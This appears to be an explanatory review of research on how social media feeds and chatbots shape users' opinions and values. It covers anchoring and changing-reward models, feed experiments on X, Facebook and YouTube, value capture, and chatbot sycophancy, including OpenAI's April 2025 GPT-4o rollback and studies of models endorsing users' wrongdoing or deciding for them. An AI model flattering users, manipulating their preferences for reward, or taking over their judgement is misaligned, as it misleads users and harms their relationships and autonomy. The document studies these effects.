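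The simulation followed 1,000 users, normally for 10,000 steps. Utility depended on how close values were to E, using the user's values for what users did themselves and the assistant's record for what they delegated. Raising α lowered the population's final utility.

For a single user in steadily changing conditions, they derived how far behind the user stays. If E moves a distance v at each step, then:

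user's distance from E = v(α + λ) / (λw)

Putting their default values of v = 0.002 and w = 0.05 into this formula gives:

| Pull towards the record (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | User's distance from E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.072 |

A pull of 0.4 leaves the user five times as far behind as no pull does, but an assistant that learns faster removes most of the difference. The user would have trouble noticing the problem, because the distance between them and the assistant's record is v/λ, which does not depend on α. That distance is 0.02 in each of the first three rows, so a user who checks only whether the assistant understands them will be equally reassured in all three cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

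In this simple case, the assistant delays people but doesn't stop them, because their values still change as fast as conditions do. Sudden changes cause more trouble. When E shifted by 0.8 all at once, users took much longer to regain 90% of their former utility if their assistants had a strong pull and a low learning rate. After a shift of 1.5, users with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with α at 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants.

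These results depend heavily on E. In the model, people score higher the better their values fit their society, so a pull in any other direction lowers their score almost by definition. If a country began to persecute a minority and an assistant helped someone stay tolerant, the assistant's help would lower that person's score. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary, and they do not present utility as a measure of what is right.

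The paper also suggests letting the pull weaken whenever a user is far from E. In the simulation, this released people from outdated values. In practice, somebody would have to decide where E is, and a company that could decide this would have a lot of power over its users. The paper relies on equations and simulations, with no data from real users, so it shows how anchoring could happen, not that any existing assistant causes it.

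### When earlier and later selves disagree

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use one model to describe two ways a system can fail when its users' preferences change. A system that serves whatever its users want at each moment can gain by changing what they want, while one that keeps serving what they wanted at the start can stop them from changing.

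Reinforcement learning usually assumes that a single, unchanging reward function scores every action. The 2024 model, called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, lets the scoring change along with the person. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world outside the person.
- Θ, the possible states of the person, covering anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
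- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T, the probabilities of moving to each new state of the world and the person, given the current ones and the AI's action.
- R_θ, a reward function for each personal state θ, which scores actions as the person in that state would.

In one of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. A nudge makes her energised, and without one she is tired again. When tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Over five days, the totals for two policies are:

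| Who judges each day | Never nudge | Nudge every day |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 50 | −500 |
| Energised Diana | −500 | 500 |
| Diana as she is that day | 50 | 300 |
| Diana as she is at the end | 50 | 500 |

The two Dianas rank the policies in opposite orders. In the third row, nudging scores −100 on the first day, when she is still tired, and 100 on each of the other four. A trainer that maximises her satisfaction day by day would therefore override her wishes at the start, as would one that maximises her judgement at the end. A trainer that always follows her first wishes would leave her on the couch.

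Many people would side with energised Diana. But Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for a different story, in which the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob never wants to see them. Once he believes them, he always wants to see them and thinks he should have seen them all along. Here, most people would side with Bob's earlier self. Since the numbers are identical, no formula that uses only the numbers can give the answer most people want in both cases.

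The table's rows roughly match ways of training real systems. A recommender trained on clicks over a long period values each click by the user's preferences at that moment. Standard chatbot training partly resembles judgement at the end, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and flattering or misleading the rater can raise the answer's rating. Software that learns someone's preferences once and then serves them indefinitely follows the first self.

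Following Bob's original preferences protects him only if he starts out sceptical. If the software learns his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him the theories and try to bring him back if he drifts away from them. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he will give the same answer if the software has never let him drift away.

An AI that keeps serving a person's early wish can also change them in ways they did not foresee. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who longs to be a poet. His AI assistant encourages him until he becomes one, and he hates it. An assistant that is loyal to his original ambition keeps encouraging him anyway.

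Making the software plan less far ahead sometimes helps. Over two days, nudging Diana scores 0 and leaving her alone scores 20, so software that maximises day-by-day satisfaction would leave her alone. Over three days, nudging scores 100 and leaving her alone scores 30, so it would nudge her. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who can change once and cannot change back. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average in the long run, software that maximises moment-by-moment satisfaction will always change them, provided it plans far enough ahead.

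But optimising only one step ahead has its own problems. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the feed less later, and only a system that counts later clicks can take that into account. YouTube explored optimising over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious objective lets the AI act only if every possible self would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing, so it would do nothing for either Diana or Bob. They conclude that designers will have to accept such caution or decide which influences are legitimate, which is the question Ammann's test is meant to answer.

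The model also works only if scores from different selves are comparable. Adding tired Diana's −100 to energised Diana's 400 assumes that a point means the same to both, which would be hard to establish from surveys or clicks.

Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait and sycophantic chatbots as evidence from deployed systems. Both fit the model's predictions, but neither shows that the systems changed what anyone wanted. People may click on misleading headlines or reward flattery because they already respond to such things.

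### Likes, follower counts and streaks

Platforms also show people numbers about themselves. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that such numbers can replace the values they are supposed to measure, a process he calls value capture. Someone whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number. That version then takes over their thinking about what to do.

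Suppose an illustrator joins a platform to share drawings and talk with other artists. Quick sketches of cats get 400 likes and careful studies of hands get 12, so the illustrator starts to draw more cats. So far the likes are only an incentive, and a professional might do the same for money while still believing the hand studies were better. Value capture occurs if the illustrator comes to see the hand studies as failures because they got 12 likes.

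An ordinary incentive gives people a new reason to act but doesn't change their standards, so they can still complain that the pay rewards the wrong work. Someone whose values have been captured has lost the standard behind that complaint. If the platform hid its like counts, a professional illustrator who had only been responding to the incentive would go back to drawing hands. An illustrator whose values had been captured would no longer know which drawings were good.

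Follower counts can work the same way. A historian who wanted to be worth listening to may start to judge that by how many people listen, and lose interest in a question that only forty specialists care about. Streaks, which count the days in a row that someone has used an app, measure something even further from the original goal. A person learning Portuguese to talk to their in-laws may do the easiest lesson at five to midnight to save a 300-day streak, and put off calling the in-laws because a call does not extend the streak.

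Nguyen thinks numbers have an advantage because they are clear, easy to compare and easy to defend to other people. Saying that a post reached 10,000 people is simpler than explaining why it was worth writing. But an institution that wants to compare millions of people has to leave out whatever is particular to each of them. Nguyen compares captured values to off-the-rack clothes, which aren't fitted to the wearer. People who adopt such values stop adjusting their idea of what matters in light of their own experience.

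Nguyen admires games, which also use points. Players can care intensely about winning for an evening and then stop caring when the game is over. Likes, however, attach points to conversations that people were already having for other reasons, and the scoring never ends.

Value capture can happen without software that learns. A chronological feed could cause it by displaying likes. Ranking by engagement probably strengthens this effect because it shows posts that are likely to get likes to more people, so the illustrator who ignores like counts reaches fewer people as well as getting fewer likes.

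Numbers can also help people pursue what they value. Someone who cares about their health may learn from a step counter that they walk far less than they thought. A streak can keep a beginner studying a language until it becomes rewarding, much as chocolate helps Callard's music student through a symphony. A number is useful as long as the person still asks whether it tracks what they care about and would ignore it if it did not.

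Nguyen supports the idea mainly with examples and argument. He also cites research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who found that rankings of American law schools changed how schools spent their money and how applicants decided which school was best. This evidence comes from real institutions, though not from feeds. On a social media platform, researchers would have to show that people had changed their minds about which posts were good. Finding that people post more of whatever earns likes would not be enough, since the professional who draws cats for money would do that too.

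## What experiments with feeds have found

People who choose different feeds already differ in other ways, so researchers have to assign feeds at random to learn whether a feed's ranking changes its users. The large experiments that do this have mostly measured political attitudes. One common measure is affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about supporters of their own party and supporters of the other.

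### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. About three-quarters said they normally used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

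The experiment measured the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off among the other 3,759.

| At the end of the experiment | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users who switched to the algorithm | Algorithm users who stayed | Algorithm users who switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
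| Policy priorities shared with Republicans (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on moved all four figures in a conservative direction, by amounts that chance is unlikely to explain. Turning it off had no significant effect on any of them. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, turning the algorithm on had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group past about 5% of the others. Neither change affected which party people identified with, their affective polarisation or their well-being.

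After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. This fits the idea that long-standing users had already changed in the same way. But people's feeds before the experiment were not randomly assigned, and the chronological users were slightly older, more educated and keener on hard news. When Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, they still found an effect from turning the algorithm on but none from turning it off. They could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to choose a chronological feed and to react differently to an algorithmic one.

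The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. A browser extension collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal posts about 3% more common. It showed 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off would therefore still see posts from many of the accounts it had led them to follow.

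Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, so this explanation rests on comparing different people. It may also be incomplete, because some opinions shifted by 5 to 7 percentage points while the share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points. Some people may have kept opinions they had formed, whoever they followed afterwards.

The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. For them, the feed strengthened leanings that many already had. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the shift may be a by-product of ranking by engagement at a time when the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative.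 If so, the same kind of ranking could push people to the left in another country or year.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found nothing comparable. During the 2020 American election campaign, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, gave some users chronological feeds for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet their political knowledge, polarisation over issues and feelings about the parties did not change significantly.

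A related experiment kept Facebook's algorithm on but changed which sources it favoured. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 users. For about half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, which reduced it from 54% to 36% of what these users saw. After up to three months, the researchers found no effect on eight measures of political attitudes, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The users did become more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw.

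These results could be explained by effects that last after an algorithmic feed is switched off. Nearly all the participants had used such a feed before, so it may already have influenced them by the time the researchers removed it. Gauthier and colleagues add that experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, and so stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed, did find some political effects. Leaving reduced polarisation in 2018 and seemed to reduce support for Trump in 2020, though the 2020 result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

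But the platforms also differed in what they showed. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, compared with roughly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X. The two teams defined political content differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. An algorithm that ranks few political posts has less opportunity to change users' views on issues such as Ukraine.

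The researchers also measured different outcomes. The Facebook team mostly tested whether people moved towards their own side, so a general shift to the right would have partly cancelled out, with conservatives moving towards their side and liberals away from theirs. Both teams did measure affective polarisation, and neither found an effect on it.

If earlier use had fixed people's opinions, recent joiners might respond more strongly than people who had been on Facebook for years. Nyhan and colleagues looked for this sign of persistence in their data and found no difference by length of use or by age. This is only weak evidence against persistence, because the experiment left the algorithm running and changed only its sources. Persistence is a good explanation of the results on X, but on Facebook it is one possibility among several.

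### Re-ranking hostile posts

Other researchers have changed the attitudes of existing users by choosing more carefully which posts to move. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The extension moved posts that had at least four of them.

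The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American users. It lasted ten days, and the extension began to move posts only after the third day. In one trial, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced the number of these posts that people saw by 91%. In a separate trial, it added about eleven hostile posts a day, which raised exposure to them by 23%. Each trial had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

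People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated it about 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison makes the effects sound larger than they are, since the margins of error allow for effects from almost nothing to more than 4 points. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts also felt about 5 points less angry, and those who saw more felt about 5 points angrier, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants noticed no change in their feeds, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

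In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. They chose three of these through a competition among researchers. The experiment ran for about six months around the 2024 American election and included 9,386 people, about 2,700 of whom kept their normal feeds.

| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity |
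| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, outrage and similar content |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives said something unexpected |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats |
| Add News | Inserted news on the user's interests from 95 reliable sources with varied politics |

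Taken together, the rankers reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone in the middle of the group past about one person in a hundred. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. They also found no effect on knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained more news.

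The rankers could change feeds only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though those who dropped out did not differ much from the rest. Both problems make the results less certain, and the desktop limit probably made the effects smaller than they would be if a platform adopted the rankers.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that people may dislike bad news and posts that contradict what they believe. If so, this modestly supports the premise that people give lower ratings to feeds that show them things they do not yet want. The rankers reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but raised it on X by 0.32 minutes, so people do not always spend less time on a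 feed they rate lower.

### Recommendations on YouTube

YouTube's critics have long claimed that its recommendations lead viewers to ever more extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested a version of this claim on a site they built to look like YouTube. In three of their four experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. For some people, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others three did.

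The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who got them chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos, about the same change as if they had picked at random. But in most comparisons the researchers found no effect on opinions, and the few shifts they did find were at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The opening video did affect the opinions of moderates, so the videos could persuade people.

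In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues showed viewers a fixed sequence of videos that became steadily more extreme. These sequences also had little effect on opinions. The real recommendations the researchers collected from YouTube did not become more extreme as people watched, and after an extreme video they tended to be slightly more moderate.

Viewers' own choices may matter more than YouTube's recommendations. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, co-author of another study of YouTube, as saying that someone who followed its recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than users typically do. This casts doubt on the idea that the algorithm leads unwilling viewers to extreme content, but it does not show where viewers' tastes came from.

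The sessions in the experiments by Liu and colleagues lasted 23 minutes on average, so the experiments could not detect effects that take months to develop. YouTube had also changed its recommendations in 2019 after public criticism, and the earlier version may have had effects that the later one does not.

### Opinions, values and identity

The critics' argument is about how people come to care about things, which these experiments hardly examined. Someone can change their mind about Zelensky because of new information or a persuasive post without changing their values. Policy priorities are closer to values, since they involve judging what matters most, but a person may rank inflation higher simply because they have heard more about it.

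None of the experiments measured whether people explored fewer interests, gave up demanding pursuits or became less sure of who they were. The closest question is in the well-being survey that Stray and colleagues used, which asks people whether their daily life has been "filled with things that interest me". A person with a satisfying feed could agree with that without caring deeply about anything. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* used a questionnaire about values to re-rank people's feeds, but did not test whether the new feeds changed anyone's values.

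The participants were also all adults, whereas the argument is strongest for teenagers. In the experiment on X, their average age was about 50. Most participants had probably settled on an occupation, a religion or lack of one, and a circle of friends long before they joined the platform.

Experiments that assign feeds to individuals also miss effects that reach everyone. Stray and colleagues point out that if a platform changed its ranking for all users, journalists, politicians and other people who post would adapt. A person in a control group still reads what those people write and talks to friends who use ordinary feeds. If feeds had changed what a whole generation talks about, both groups would be affected, and comparing them would not reveal the change.

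### Small effects, or people already changed

Defenders of feeds can reasonably argue from these results that feeds seem unlikely to substantially change anyone's character. Opinions about current events, such as a court case, are probably easier to change than values because people hold them more loosely. Yet seven weeks of X's algorithm moved such opinions by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and three months of changes on Facebook did not measurably move them.

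The experiments give little sign that small effects would build up over the years. In the ten-day experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people's ratings of the other party changed by 2 points or slightly more. In the six-month Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties changed by 1.5 points. If such effects grew steadily, the longer experiment should have found a much larger one. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different rankers and measures, but it suggests that people's attitudes shift when their feed changes and then stay about the same.

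Experiments that measure opinions are weaker evidence about values if values change in a different way. Feeds might affect values more by changing how people spend their evenings than through the views they present. For example, a listener who never returns to a Bartók quartet after the first hearing may keep all their political opinions, so an experiment that measures only those opinions would not detect the loss, however large it was.

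Critics can also argue that the experiments compare people whom feeds have already changed, so showing a long-time user a different feed for a few months would not reveal how feeds shaped that person in the first place. The experiment on X supports this, because the algorithm had an effect only on people who had not been using it.

The other experiments make it harder to believe that long-time users can no longer change. Piccardi and colleagues altered the attitudes of people who already used X's algorithmic feed, and seeing fewer hostile posts had about as large an effect as seeing more. At least some of what those users had absorbed from earlier feeds was reversible within a week. Hostility towards a party may be easier to reverse than a habit of following certain people, and both may be easier to reverse than values formed at fifteen. But critics would need evidence for that beyond a lack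 of effects in adults.

### Earlier fears about new media

People have often said that the harm done by a new medium will become clear only with time. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) traces similar fears through several centuries. In the 18th century, critics worried that novels caused "reading mania" and immoral behaviour. Many parents today would rather their children listened to a radio play than used their phones, but in 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking.

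Orben describes a cycle that begins when a new technology becomes popular and people start to worry about its effects on young people. Politicians then ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they treat each technology as unlike any before it, and they work too slowly to guide policy. By the time they have useful results, people are worrying about something else. People who doubt the danger tend to hear that the technology's full effects will take longer to appear. Critics who attribute every null result to persistence are giving much the same answer.

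This history is a good reason not to treat public alarm as evidence that feeds are either harmful or safe. If people worry about almost every new medium, they would worry about feeds whether or not feeds were dangerous. The history also doesn't show that earlier media changed nothing. If Putnam was right to blame television for part of the decline in American civic life, a medium can change how people live even when the loudest fears about it are wrong.

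A feed learns from each user, whereas a radio station broadcasts the same programme to everyone, so the mechanisms that critics propose are more plausible for feeds than for radio. But people have claimed before that the newest medium is uniquely hard to resist. In 1935, the director of the Child Study Association of America thought radio worse than anything that had come before it, because "no locks will keep this intruder out".

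## What happens when chatbots judge on the user's behalf

A feed influences people mainly by choosing which of other people's posts they see, whereas a chatbot will tell them directly whether they did the right thing. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

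A man might walk out of his sister's birthday dinner because she joked about his job, then ask a chatbot that night whether he overreacted. The chatbot could say that the joke was cruel and he was right to leave, or that the joke sounds hurtful but his sister may be upset too, and he could ring her to find out. If he rates the answer straight away, he may well prefer to hear that he was right. At that point he doesn't know whether a phone call would have ended the quarrel, and his sister has no say in the rating.

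If a preference model trained on such choices scores the comforting answer half a point higher than the other, it predicts that 62% of raters will choose the comforting answer. Training can then make the chatbot almost certain to give that answer. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Its training score is highest when it gives the comforting answer e^(0.5/β) times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, that is about 148 times as often, even though 38% of raters would have chosen the other answer.

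Optimising a chatbot for approval can also reward it for making up the user's mind. The man may not know whether he overreacted, and a confident verdict may please him more than a question about what he owes his sister. If the chatbot gives that verdict, he leaves with a conclusion he did not work out himself.

A human flatterer usually wants something, and bystanders may notice the flattery. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a chatbot has no such motive and usually agrees with people in private. Users come away with a flattering picture of themselves that nobody else was there to question.

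### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

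The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter, earlier statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

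Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

A trial that counts thumbs-up clicks is unlikely to reveal a fault that training on such clicks helped to cause. The episode is therefore good evidence that users' approval can mislead a company about its own product. It is weaker evidence about what caused the fault, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. The fault was blatant enough that the company spotted it within three days, partly through users' feedback, but a slighter tendency to agree with users could last much longer.

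### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 chatbot models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

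A third set of 6,560 statements described harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models' average endorsement rate was 47%, but the researchers counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the act. A typical model gave a clear answer for only about 1,400 of the statements, so it endorsed far fewer than half of the full set.

The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to learn how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, then read an answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Participants then rated themselves on scales from 1 to 7.

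| Difference between the endorsing and the critical chatbot | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

These are large effects for one answer or one short conversation, though they were smaller when people discussed a real conflict. Participants rated the endorsing answers about 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the chatbot for similar questions. A friendlier tone did not change how much the answers swayed them. In one experiment, participants who believed a person had written the answer trusted it more than those who thought it came from AI, but both groups were equally swayed.

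The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often read attempts at neutral answers as agreement. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap arose because endorsement made people less willing to apologise, and how much because criticism made them more willing. The researchers also measured intentions straight afterwards, so nobody knows how many quarrels lasted longer as a result. When people discussed their own conflicts, no outsider had judged who was right, so some of those who became surer of themselves may have had good reason.

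Still, the result bears on how people form values, because answers that endorsed the user were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A friend who says "she probably thought you were laughing too" gives the man from the birthday dinner something to weigh against his anger. One flattering answer won't change what he thinks he owes his family, but if he takes every quarrel to a chatbot that agrees with him, he will seldom have to ask himself what he owes them.

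### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contained

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in ordinary use. The team, two of whose four members worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with its chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" if any of three things is true, and more so the further it goes:

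1. the person has a false picture of the world;
2. the person judges what is good or right in a way that doesn't reflect what they really value;
3. the person acts against what they value.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could mislead this person by describing the forest as scrubland. It could pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking the economy above the environment when they otherwise wouldn't. Or it could draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think. The researchers define values as lasting principles that people have to discover for themselves, so a chatbot could disempower someone even by giving them better values than their own. They connect the extreme case to Temple's "death of our humanity", discussed earlier, but they measured something much more modest.

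One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as most requests for help with code, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, a severe case is one where Claude confirms a delusion or invents information. For value judgements, it is one where the user systematically hands over moral judgement, for example by saying that they trust only Claude's ethical guidance. Anthropic's summary gives these approximate rates:

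| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases of each kind therefore occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. The ratings are rough. When people checked them, more than 95% were within one level of the human rating, a lenient test on a four-level scale.

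In the typical case involving value judgements, a user repeatedly asks whether they are wrong or whether their partner is manipulative. Claude calls the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and says what to do, and the user accepts this. In cases involving actions, Claude writes whole messages to a lover or relative, and the user sends them unchanged. Users almost always ask for this, and Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgement, with Claude going along instead of turning the question back to them.

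All these figures measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's power over a patient who depends on the doctor's knowledge and prescriptions. That power could do harm, but it usually helps. Raters can't tell from a transcript what someone's values are. They can see that a woman asked whether to leave her husband and that Claude said yes, but not whether she would have decided the same on her own.

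The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgements in this sample, although the study documents many opportunities for them. The method would miss most such cases if they existed, because a person who had adopted Claude's values would have little reason to complain of it in the same conversation.

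### Why users approve

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern was similar across topics, so it does not arise simply because users rate some topics, such as coding, more harshly than others.

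Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief also gave higher ratings than average. This fits the premise that satisfaction cannot reveal a loss, since people who still hold the belief see nothing to complain about. But ratings were well below average when there were signs, often statements of regret, that someone had acted or judged against their own values. At least some people notice this kind of harm, and when they do, their ratings reflect it.

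High ratings do not prove that users liked the distortion itself. Someone may have enjoyed an answer for its warmth and detail, and might have enjoyed a more balanced one just as much. The researchers could not show users an alternative for comparison. People who click the rating buttons may also differ from those who don't.

Training does not have to follow these clicks either. The researchers had Claude write 360 test conversations designed to draw a model into judging or deciding for the user, and generated 32 answers to each. They then picked the answers scored highest by a standard Anthropic preference model, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much in either direction.

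The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude changed, people grew more willing to confide in it, or different people were leaving ratings. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models.

### Companions and loneliness

Some people want company from a chatbot more than advice. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters ranging from fictional heroes to romantic partners. Only 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main purpose, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot.

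People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, but among people with equally intensive use, those who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being. This gap was about as large as the one between single people and others in the same analysis. It was wider among those who used the chatbots most and among those who confided in them most, but only when the researchers classified people by their stated main purpose. When they classified people by how they described the relationship, companionship still went with lower well-being, but the gap was no wider in either group.

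The researchers surveyed people only once, so they cannot tell whether low well-being came before or after seeking companionship from a chatbot. People with few close friends were more likely to seek it, and people who are already unhappy may be too. Zhang and colleagues offer this explanation, but also raise the possibility that chatbots displace human contact. In a Stanford news report (2026), one of the researchers, Diyi Yang, said that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", which sounds like a causal claim that a single survey cannot support. The survey is also evidence against the idea that chatbot companions make up for a lack of friends. If they did, they should have been linked to better well-being among people with few friends than among others, and the researchers found no sign of that.

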